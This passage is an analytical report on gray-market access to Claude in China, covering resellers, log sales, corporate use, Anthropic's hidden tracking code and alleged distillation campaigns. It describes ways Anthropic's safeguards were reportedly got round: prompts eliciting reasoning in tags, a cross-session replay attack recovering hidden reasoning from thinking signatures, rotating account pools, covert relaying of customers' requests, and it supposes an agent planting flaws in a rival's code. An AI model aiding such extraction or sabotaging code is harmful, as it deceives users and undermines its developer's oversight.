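All messages between a station's customers and Claude pass through the operator's server, where the operator can store them. The log of a coding job can contain the developer's instructions, parts of her company's code, the agent's steps and the fix she finally accepted. A distiller who has such logs doesn't need to invent realistic and varied prompts.

A lab that buys such logs can train on Claude's answers without sending Anthropic a request. The requests in the logs come from real programmers with unrelated problems, so they look like ordinary use. The lab has no account for Anthropic to close, and Anthropic's terms do not bind it.

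Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access only attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. Qian reports this but says that systematic harvesting and sale remain unverified. Later in the same article, she writes that user data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets, which is a stronger claim than her evidence supports. She found several collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The collections show that Claude's outputs circulate as training data, but they may have come from transfer stations or been generated by their makers with ordinary accounts.

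There is better evidence that buyers exist. The partner in the testing website told 华尔街见闻 that many stations have had offers for their users' data, mainly from third parties who want it for distillation. He also said that most stations keep no logs because they know that selling them is illegal, but he heard this from the operators, who would be unlikely to admit otherwise. Lenhard quotes a forum user who calls distillation a "multi-billion RMB industry chain" with its own intermediaries. The post is weak evidence because the user is anonymous and declines to name any company.

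Anthropic has made the most specific allegation of a sale. According to the Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for face recognition, bought records of users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor and used them for distillation. The vendor had allegedly stored what the users wrote when they reached Claude through a resale service. If this is right, at least one large company has done what Qian described in May only as a possibility.

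Unlike the forum posts, the allegation identifies a buyer and a method. But it comes from a company with a commercial interest, and SenseTime is not among the six companies that the American agencies accused in their advisory, published two days earlier. Anthropic could not have learned of the sale from the users' traffic alone. It would have needed other evidence, such as the vendor's records or an informant.

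A lab that runs its own resale service would not need to buy logs. According to 안, Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran such a service through a separate company that hid the connection, and that the service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. (안 discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax in South Korea.) Owning such a service would let MiniMax collect its customers' conversations, but would not by itself show that MiniMax had trained on them.

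Customers lose their privacy whether or not anyone trains on the logs. 华尔街见闻 reports that one user of a shared account found the model could retrieve files strangers had uploaded. Qian also mentions developers warning each other about fraud and blackmail using leaked conversations.

### How large the market is

Nobody has measured the market's total sales or its number of users. In one office building in Beijing's university district, six of about 30 tenants resell access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. 안 reports that The Information estimates the whole trade at thousands to tens of thousands of resellers. IANS, covering the story three days after publication, gave only the figure "tens of thousands".

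*Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru counted more than 10,000 transfer-station servers. The count gives little idea of sales, because one business can run many servers and a server may handle ten customers or ten thousand. In May 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched a service offering Claude alongside GPT, Gemini and Chinese models, and within a week it had 1.7 million registered users by his own count. That figure includes people who never used Claude, and he was heavily subsidising the tokens at the time.

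Singapore's usage statistics offer an indirect sign of Chinese demand. Qian notes that in April 2026 Singapore led the world in use of Claude per person. It is a convenient place to route Chinese traffic through, and Qian says she reaches Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection. But Singapore is also a rich city full of programmers and regional headquarters, and cities often rank above whole countries in use per person. Some of the use may come from the local offices of Chinese companies, which would be Chinese demand but not resale. The time of day at which people use Claude would not help much to separate these groups, because Singapore and China share a time zone.

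## Claude Code inside Chinese technology companies

Many programmers at Chinese technology companies write code with Claude and clearly like it, and some of their employers pay for it. It is harder to tell whether the companies depend on it, because a company can prefer a tool and still manage well enough without it. It also matters which programmers use Claude, since most of them are not involved in training AI models.

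### Ant and ByteDance

Large Chinese companies have ways of reaching Claude that individuals in China lack. The Financial Times described several in mid-2026. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that Ant gave its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an intranet connected to Ant's Singapore business. ByteDance did not arrange access itself, but in 2026 it began reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, five employees told the Financial Times. The engineers use these over VPNs.

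Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure, according to The Free Press Journal's summary of the same investigation. This breaks Anthropic's ownership rule but reportedly no American or Chinese law.

Anthropic probably finds ByteDance's arrangement harder to stop than Ant's. Ant's corporate accounts in Singapore belong to a named customer, and once Anthropic connects that customer to Ant, it can close them all. ByteDance's engineers look like unrelated individuals with their own subscriptions. The link between them is in ByteDance's expense records, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic can look for other signs, such as a computer set to Chinese time, but these don't show who employs the user.

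Anthropic told the Financial Times that it is the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. If that is right, a ByteDance office in Singapore that loses access to Claude can switch to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without breaking an ownership rule.

ByteDance is willing to pay even though it makes its own coding tool, Trae. The engineers WIRED interviewed preferred Claude to Chinese models for code. In January 2026 the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai and Hangzhou and found none who used a Chinese coding tool, according to ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026). They used the American tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. Wang warned that her sample probably had some confirmation bias, and Chinese coding tools have improved since January.

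### The teams that build AI models

Claude can speed up the training of ByteDance's next language model only if the company's model-building teams use it, not just the programmers who fix its video app. Much less is known about the model-building teams.

The best direct observation comes from a group of foreign writers and researchers who toured Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that the group met technicians who used Claude Code to build their models, including one who gave it instructions in English. But the visitors met only a few people at each company and could not tell how typical they were. Lambert's *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) also describes Chinese developers as keen on Claude despite the ban. Lambert was in the same group, so his account adds little independent evidence.

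Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes more detailed allegations. It alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, to create reinforcement learning environments and to research model designs, and that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. If Anthropic is right, these are clear cases of outsourcing. The American agencies also allege that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software work.

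Zhipu's alleged use is harder to classify. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, filter training data and judge other models' outputs. If Zhipu trained its models on any of that material, as Anthropic thinks likely, it was distilling Claude as well as outsourcing work to it.

Anthropic can see the requests sent to Claude, so it has a good basis for saying what sort of help a lab wanted. It cannot tell from them how much of Claude's work the lab kept, or how long the lab's own engineers would have taken without it. Outsiders also have to rely largely on trust when Anthropic attributes the requests to a particular lab. Beijing rejects the related accusations of distillation as "groundless", according to *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026).

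Zhang Chi worked until 2026 at Seed, the ByteDance division that makes the models behind its Doubao chatbot, and is now a professor at Peking University. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, he says he finds Claude Code and Codex extremely useful and Chinese models useless for the jobs he cares about. But he is talking about his university research, so the interview is evidence of one well-informed Chinese researcher's preferences, not of how Seed builds Doubao.

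Some model builders at several Chinese labs have probably used Claude in their work. There are no public figures for how many have, what share of a lab's code Claude writes, or how much a lab slows down when it loses its Claude accounts.

### The hidden code in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic added code to Claude Code that looked for signs of a Chinese user. Anthropic dates the experiment to March, and ChinAI dates the release to April. Anthropic did not announce the change. At the end of June, security researchers and developers who had examined the program posted their findings on Reddit and GitHub.

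Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's address, but customers of transfer stations have to change this setting to the station's address. The hidden code compared the address with a concealed list of domains, searched it for the names of Chinese labs, and checked the computer's time zone. It then recorded the result in the standing instructions sent with each request, using changes as small as a different apostrophe character or date format, so that a person would still see an ordinary English sentence.

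The station would forward the request with the mark still in it, and Anthropic's servers could read the mark. This exposed users whom the station would otherwise have hidden. The method depended on secrecy, because a station that knew about the marks could restore the normal punctuation before forwarding the request.

On 30 June Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed the practice on X. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised reselling and protect against distillation, The Standard reported. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), he said his team had since introduced stronger protections and had for a while been planning to remove the code. He promised to remove it fully in the next release.

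Anthropic had a legitimate purpose, which was to find people who were breaking its terms. Hiding the check is harder to defend, because the program also ran on the computers of ordinary customers, who had no way of knowing that it inspected their settings for this purpose. Users on Reddit's Claude forum considered the check "reasonable, if sneaky", in ChinAI's summary.

### Alibaba's ban

Alibaba reacted within days, telling staff in an internal notice on 2 July that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and was now on its list of high-risk software. The company banned employees from using the tool in the office from 10 July and told them to use Qoder, its own coding platform, instead. Shen reported the ban in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026) for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

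Security may not have been the only motive. In a June letter to American senators, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. That accusation would have given Alibaba a reason to remove Claude from its employees' computers, apart from any concern about the hidden time-zone check.

On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry oversees, publicly warned that several versions of Claude Code could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent, according to The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*. The database too called this a "back door".

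"Back door" is too strong a term for what the developers described. It usually means a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or control it, whereas this code sent a small amount of information to a company that was already receiving the user's instructions and parts of her source code. "Covert tracking" would be fair. Alibaba's wider worry still has some merit, because a coding agent can read files and run commands, and a vendor that hid one function in an update could hide another.

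The official advice was also milder than the label. The Chinese government body behind the database told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the tracking code. Upgrading would let them keep using an American product that its maker forbids them to use.

### How Chinese programmers reacted

ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, covered the most popular replies to a question on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, about Alibaba's ban. The thread had 1.6 million views and 315 responses.

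One popular reply was plainly nationalist and accused Claude of going overboard. Another compared the affair with a hidden joke in Ant Design, Alibaba's free library of buttons and other parts for websites. The joke covered the buttons in snow on Christmas Day. Users who had not known about it were furious, many called it a back door, and some large companies made their programmers switch to other libraries. The writer thought it would be bizarre to tolerate Anthropic's tracking after that reaction.

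The reply with the most votes came from a user called Morgan, who seemed to know the industry well. Morgan described the usual policy at large Chinese companies as "secretly use it". They could not buy Claude Code officially, so they ignored it when employees found their own subscriptions or intermediaries, and sometimes reimbursed them. This matches what the Financial Times heard about ByteDance. Morgan also wrote that the companies had their own coding tools but their programmers rarely used them.

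Morgan predicted that every mainstream Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday, but Ding notes that this did not happen. Chang (2026) reported in *Beyond Claude Code* on 11 July that Chinese firms were rapidly adopting local tools, but programmers can adopt them without giving up Claude Code.

The research firm IDC credits Qoder with 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding tools. Ding could not find IDC's method and suspects that the figure comes from surveys of companies. If so, it would include companies that bought Qoder for all their staff but miss any engineers there who also use Claude through private subscriptions.

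Even Alibaba's ban may have been narrower than it looked. A reader commented under Ding's article that Alibaba employees had told him about a year earlier that they could run Claude on a remote server through an internal platform, which kept it away from the files on their own computers. When the ban came, they told him that running Claude Code on their own machines was more convenient, and that its model was better than what they got in Qoder. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it suggests why a company might ban the program from laptops and keep using the model.

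### Why rely on a rival's agent, and why not

The main reason to use Claude is that it does the job better. An agent that finds a bug on the first attempt saves an hour of a programmer's time, which usually costs more than the tokens. Chinese models are cheaper. On some tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much as Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, according to OpenRouter figures relayed by OODA Loop. But transfer stations usually resell Claude at about a seventh of its official price, so a Chinese programmer willing to use one can get Claude for roughly what GLM costs, as long as the reseller really supplies it.

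But an agent has to read code to repair it, so the provider receives the code, which is a security risk for a payments company. A lab that has Claude build its training environments also shows Anthropic, a direct competitor, how it trains its models. Anthropic's September report illustrates the danger, since it publicly describes what Alibaba and SenseTime were allegedly working on.

Choosing a Chinese model does not always prevent leaks. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests on to Claude. Some came from an engineer who was building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company and believed he was using Moonshot's model, Kimi. His requests exposed internal code and working passwords or keys from several major Chinese companies.

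Access can also end suddenly. ByteDance's Trae had offered Claude to its users but removed it as soon as Anthropic began to enforce its ownership rule, according to DIGITIMES's *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. Trae offered other models and stayed in business, but a product that depended on Claude alone would have stopped working.

An individual programmer can lose access to Claude Code with little disruption. In April 2026, the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost his access just after Anthropic announced its identity checks, The Information reported. By the weekend he was using Codex, another American agent, so he may have depended on American models more than on any one company.

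A more speculative risk is that an agent could plant flaws in the code it writes. A provider that can recognise a rival lab's requests could, in principle, send back a training script that runs but wastes computing time, or a server program with a weakness that the provider knows about. The accusations against Claude Code in July did not include planting flaws. Tests and human review would catch some flaws, but the effects of a subtle one in a training script could be mistaken for an ordinary disappointing result. This risk is a reasonable argument for a lab to use a model that runs on its own machines for its most valuable code.

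Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, expects more Chinese companies to drop foreign AI tools because of security worries and the country's drive for self-reliance, The Next Web reports. Domestic alternatives include Tencent's CodeBuddy, ByteDance's Trae and ZCode, an agent that Zhipu built around GLM-5.2. ByteDance says Trae had 1.6 million monthly users by the end of 2025.

Programmers who switch to one of these products do not necessarily switch to a Chinese model. The agent is a program on the programmer's computer, and the model it uses may come from another company. Qoder lets users connect models of their choice, and ZCode lets them change to OpenAI's or Google's models in the middle of a project. A company can therefore report that all its programmers use a Chinese agent even if an American model writes much of the code.

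### How far behind Chinese coding models are

The Progress Index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the American frontier, but it tests more than coding agents. Judgements about coding have tended to be harsher. In June, Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind and that in coding "you can obviously tell the gap". Moonshot has released two stronger models since, so her estimate may be out of date.

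Test scores may also overstate how good Chinese models are. Zhang Chi says that team leaders at ByteDance focused on the benchmarks they were responsible for, and that good scores did not carry over to real use. In his own work he found a large gap between Chinese and American models and thought it was growing, although he says every big Chinese technology company has a model close to the American frontier on paper. He was apparently speaking before DeepSeek released V4 in April.

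Some American users are less critical. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release in July. He said it "just seems snappier" than Claude Fable. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, finds Chinese models "pretty close on code and research". Neither man was describing the long, difficult engineering jobs where a better model helps most, so they and Zhang may all be right about their own work. Zhang's experience is probably the better guide for a lab that trains models.

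### What access is worth to a lab

Even a large gap between two coding agents makes a smaller difference to a lab's overall work, because coding is only part of it. The following example uses assumed figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A Chinese lab has a project that would take 100 days without any agent. Half of that time goes on coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and arguing about the results. An agent makes the coding *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then speeds up by

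$$S = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/k}$$

With an American agent and *k* = 3, the coding takes about 17 days and the project about 67, so the lab works 1.5 times as fast as it would with no agent. With a domestic agent and *k* = 2, the coding takes 25 days and the project 75, so the lab works 1.33 times as fast. The American agent therefore makes the lab 12.5% faster than the domestic one does (1.5 divided by 1.33).

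A Chinese lab that loses Claude can still use a domestic agent, so the figure should compare the lab's overall speed with each agent. That puts it below 50%. The lab with Claude is 50% faster than a lab with no agent at all, and although Claude codes one and a half times as fast as the domestic agent, coding is only part of the lab's work.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Coding share | American *k* | Domestic *k* | Lab speed with American agent | Lab speed with domestic agent | Gain from access |
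|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 12.5% |
| Domestic agent nearly catches up | 50% | 3 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 5% |
| American agent pulls far ahead | 50% | 10 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 36% |
| Both agents become twice as fast | 50% | 6 | 4 | 1.71 | 1.60 | 7% |
| Coding is a small part of the work | 20% | 3 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 4% |
| Agents speed up nearly all the work | 90% | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.82 | 37.5% |

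When both agents become twice as fast, access loses value even though the American agent keeps its relative lead, because coding is then a small part of the project. The other 50 days would remain even with an infinitely fast American agent, so with a domestic agent at *k* = 2, access could never be worth more than 50%.

The coding share matters as much as the quality of the agents. A shortage of chips would reduce it, since finishing code early doesn't help if the experiment has to wait for a machine. Zhang Chi says that a full round of training took about half a year at ByteDance, against a rumoured three months at Google, and he points to Google's larger supply of chips and researchers. For a lab in that position, the 4% case may be more realistic than the starting case. If agents learn to plan experiments and interpret the results, the share of work they speed up could approach 90%, and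 losing the best agent would hurt far more.

A better agent may solve problems that the weaker one cannot, which the example's speed-up factor does not capture. The example also leaves out the time engineers lose to closed accounts, unreliable resellers and mislabeled models.

American labs can also keep their best models for themselves. Suppose an American lab has an internal agent with *k* = 6 and sells one with *k* = 3. Under the same half-and-half assumption, its own work goes 1.71 times as fast. That is 14% faster than a Chinese lab with unlimited access to the agent on sale, and 29% faster than a Chinese lab with the domestic agent. Not selling the better model to anyone gives the American lab the 14% lead, and stopping all Chinese use of the public agent would raise it to 29%.

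If the domestic agent then reached *k* = 3 while the American lab kept selling the same product, the Chinese lab would gain nothing from access, and the American lab would still have its 14% lead. So how much a Chinese lab gains from outsourcing depends less on the best model American labs have than on the best one it can buy.

### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies that use Chinese models do so mainly because of price. Chan and O'Brien reported in July that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, said it was switching to Chinese models to help cut costs. Over the month before their article, the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. Meinhold described the choice as paying either a few cents or $30 to $50 per million output tokens, and thought that more than 90% of people did not need Anthropic's best models.

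Some companies divide work between models. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, sends simpler coding jobs to Kimi and keeps frontier models for the hardest ones, according to the newsletter Invenew. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that American developers have also begun to build their own products on Chinese open-weight models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing platform Arena, says that Chinese models still lag behind the American leaders across their full range of abilities. That gap may not matter for calendar entries, sales leads and routine code.

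American companies that download a Chinese model are safer than Chinese users of Claude, because they can run it without sending any code to its developer. If DoorDash uses Moonshot's API instead, it faces much the same risks of leaking code and suddenly losing access as an Alibaba engineer using Claude Code. Planted flaws are possible either way, because nobody can yet be sure from a model's weights how it will behave.

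Both governments could interfere with this trade. Washington was weighing restrictions on Chinese models in July, and Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models. Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models, according to The Next Web. After a Chinese export ban, an American company could keep running weights it had already downloaded, but it would need to find another source for newer models.

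## The distillation campaigns against Claude, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation of distillation against a Chinese lab in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. It accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" basing its model on ChatGPT (冯, 2026, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*). OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to Congress in February 2026. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning but did not name the company behind it.

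Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February 2026, when it named three labs, listed a count for each and described what they had asked Claude to do. By September it had named four more labs, and its totals had grown more than tenfold.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In February Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges (a request to Claude and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three labs.

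An exchange can be just one step of a task. A math problem and its worked answer make one exchange, but a coding agent sends a new request at every step, so a 40-step repair takes 40 exchanges. MiniMax mainly targeted agentic coding and tool use. If each task took 40 steps, its 13 million exchanges would amount to 325,000 tasks.

DeepSeek's requests were few but varied. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. DeepSeek could then train a model on the question, the steps and the answer. Claude's reconstructed steps may not match how anyone reached the answer, but a model can still learn from them if they are sound.

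Other requests used Claude as a reward model. Suppose DeepSeek's model writes four answers to a legal question and Claude scores them 3, 5, 5 and 8 out of 10. Reinforcement learning then makes DeepSeek's model more likely to write answers like the one that scored 8.

DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

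Moonshot targeted a wider range of skills, including coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. A training example for operating a computer might pair a screenshot with Claude's next click. Later, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise as a single operation.

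Anthropic also says labs used Claude to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. For coding, Claude could write a faulty program and a set of tests that only a correct repair would pass. The student model can practice on the same task many times, so counting exchanges may understate the value of each task.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows how quickly a lab can switch to a newer model to distill from, perhaps by changing only the model name in its script. The switch alone doesn't prove distillation, since any software company might move its coding agents to a better model on the first day.

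### The seven labs in Anthropic's September report

In June 2026 Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It had not previously named a large Chinese conglomerate, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in the letter that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

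The threat report that Anthropic published on 10 September covers seven labs. It gives totals for five of them, over periods of very different lengths:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
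| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | over 1,500 |

The daily averages are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days each covers. DeepSeek's average is well above Moonshot's, although its total is about half as large. Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's two busiest weeks, so the averages do not show which lab used Claude more over the summer. The table leaves out the remaining two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax, for which Anthropic gives no totals. Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying logs of Claude conversations and MiniMax of running a disguised resale service.

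Alibaba allegedly added a fixed prompt to each request, telling Claude to write its reasoning inside text tags before giving its final answer. Customers normally can't see Claude's full reasoning trace, but this prompt led Claude to write a usable substitute in its visible response. A script could then use the tags to separate the reasoning from the answer.

Anthropic says Alibaba then turned the transcripts into supervised fine-tuning data and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The requests went to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and concentrated on software engineering, long agentic tasks, and kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Better kernels would be especially useful to a company short of chips, because they get more work out of each one.

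Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found a way to extract the hidden reasoning trace itself. When Claude answers through the API, it returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's servers look up the reasoning later in the same conversation. The labs saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text of the reasoning. Anthropic calls this a cross-session replay attack.

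Zhipu collected traces from Opus 4.8 and sent them back to Claude for cleaning, so that its GLM models could train on tidy, consistent text. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning program over ten days in June. It attributed over three million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and says most were for cleaning. The program accounts for only about a quarter of that total, so both claims can be true only if cleaning one item took several exchanges or Zhipu had other ways of cleaning. Either way, much of Zhipu's traffic reworked traces it had already collected and contained no new problems.

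In a later campaign focused on hacking, Zhipu researchers used public collections of software flaws to write "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a test system. According to Anthropic, they first tried to get solutions from Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then had another American lab's best model solve the challenges and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers. Zhipu did this before releasing GLM-5.3, which became the best open-weight model on cyber tasks.

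Xiaomi's campaign depended on its users' coding sessions and conversations with its MiMo models, which it saved and replayed to Claude. Claude rebuilt the software environments the developers had been working in, rewrote long conversations in a cleaner form and judged the quality of some answers. It also invented new conversations, writing both the developer's and the model's messages.

Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro as a free trial to gather such sessions, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but a company running a free trial for ordinary commercial reasons would also have had the most user data at the end.

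All seven labs used generally available models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

### Customers who asked Kimi and got Claude

Moonshot and DeepSeek also face a stranger allegation, that they secretly sent their own customers' live requests to Claude.

Suppose a developer pays Moonshot to use Kimi and asks Kimi to find a bug in her program. Moonshot's server forwards the request to Claude Opus through one of Moonshot's accounts, then shows her Claude's answer as if Kimi had written it. This is outsourcing, because Claude has done Kimi's work. Moonshot also saves the exchange to train a later version of Kimi to do the work itself, which is distillation.

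Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus. The 5,380 accounts it used appeared to be mainly in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek was more selective, checking incoming requests for text showing that they came from a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagging those users and relaying the requests of some of them.

Coding sessions appeal to a distiller for the same reasons that resellers' logs do, and the customer may be happier with a better answer. Xiaomi got similar prompts in a different way. Its users received MiMo's answers, and their sessions went to Claude only afterwards.

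The news agency story in ThePrint said that the two labs did this "rather than running bulk queries", which probably exaggerates how much they relied on it. Moonshot relayed about 30,000 requests a day, while its traffic to Claude averaged 250,000 a day over the three months. Anthropic also says that Moonshot harvested reasoning traces by other means.

Measuring how far Kimi depended on Claude to serve its customers requires knowing what share of all Kimi requests were relayed to Claude, as 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Anthropic does not know that share because it cannot see the requests that Moonshot's own models answered.

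Relaying can also make evaluations of Chinese models inaccurate. If a tester sends questions to Kimi through Moonshot's API and some are relayed to Claude Opus, Kimi gets credit for Claude's answers. Testers can avoid this by downloading the published weights and running the model themselves.

The customers lost control of where their data went, because a message meant for Moonshot also reached Anthropic and probably the operator of the proxy service in between. Anthropic describes one user, probably connected with the Chinese army, who uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside army facilities.

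DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests, including working credentials for a government database, from an IT operator handling data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. In another case, engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police had made a tool that used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records. An employee of a Chinese technology company exposed the specifications and strategic aims of the company's main AI programme.

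Xiaomi's replays contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services popular in America and Europe, though Anthropic found no sign that the replays included data from anyone in the United States.

Anthropic thinks these practices probably broke privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service. It admits it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relay, yet it also writes that one engineer "had no way of knowing" that his requests went to Claude. Unless Anthropic has checked what Moonshot told him, the second statement is too strong. Anthropic's own conduct also raises a privacy question, because its investigators examined the relayed material closely enough to describe it in public, and the people who wrote it had never agreed to use an Anthropic product.

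### The two sets of figures for Alibaba

In its June letter, Anthropic attributed about 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through some 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's September report gives 151 million exchanges and mentions 3,500 accounts. At first sight, traffic appears to have grown fivefold while Alibaba got rid of most of its accounts.

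The 25,000 accounts are all those Anthropic had linked to the campaign over about six weeks, while the 3,500 are those behind the traffic at its peak of nearly three million exchanges a day. Over a long campaign, the total grows as new accounts replace banned ones, even if only a few thousand are active at any one time.

The figure of 3,500 also cannot be the total for the summer, because Anthropic says that one of Alibaba's two main pools contained nearly 5,000 accounts. The report does not give the size of the other pool or an overall total. Dividing 151 million requests by 3,500 accounts gives 43,000 requests each, which therefore overstates the average. At the peak, each account was sending about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds.

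The exchange counts cover different periods, which overlap from 1 May to 5 June. If the June count was complete, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place during the overlap. At least 122 million must then have taken place in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, an average of 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter's count.

This is possible, since 2.2 million is below the reported peak. But it would mean that Alibaba more than tripled its traffic after Anthropic complained to the Senate, and kept it up for five weeks after newspapers reported the complaint on 24 June. Anthropic would have been closing accounts all this time without reducing the total.

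Another explanation is that Anthropic later recognised more of the May traffic as Alibaba's. It might have found the second pool only after it banned the first and saw the same fixed prompt coming from elsewhere. Both explanations may be true. Anthropic has not published daily counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from more Alibaba traffic and how much from better detection.

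### What Alibaba's traffic would have cost

Anthropic has not said how long the exchanges were, so any estimate of their cost depends on a guess. A reasonable middle guess is 10,000 tokens of input per exchange, such as instructions and code, and 2,000 tokens of output. At Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input and output would each cost 5 cents, so 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million.

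| Guess | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per exchange | Cost of 151 million | At a seventh of list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 cents | $4.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Middle guess | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 cents | $15 million | $2.2 million |
| Long agent sessions | 50,000 | 2,000 | 30 cents | $45 million | $6.5 million |

The last column uses the usual transfer station price of one yuan for a dollar's worth of Claude. The figure for long agent sessions is probably too high even at list price, because it doesn't include the discount for cached text. If nine-tenths of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the long sessions would also cost about $15 million.

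Nobody outside the campaign knows what Alibaba paid. Anthropic says the first pool of accounts used virtual payment cards, and that proxy services often rely on stolen cards and keys. If the services used here did so, someone else may have paid part of the bill. Even $45 million is a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size, so charging the full price would not have deterred a distiller like this.

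### How Anthropic connects an account to a lab

Anthropic first looks for linked accounts. It says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the load.

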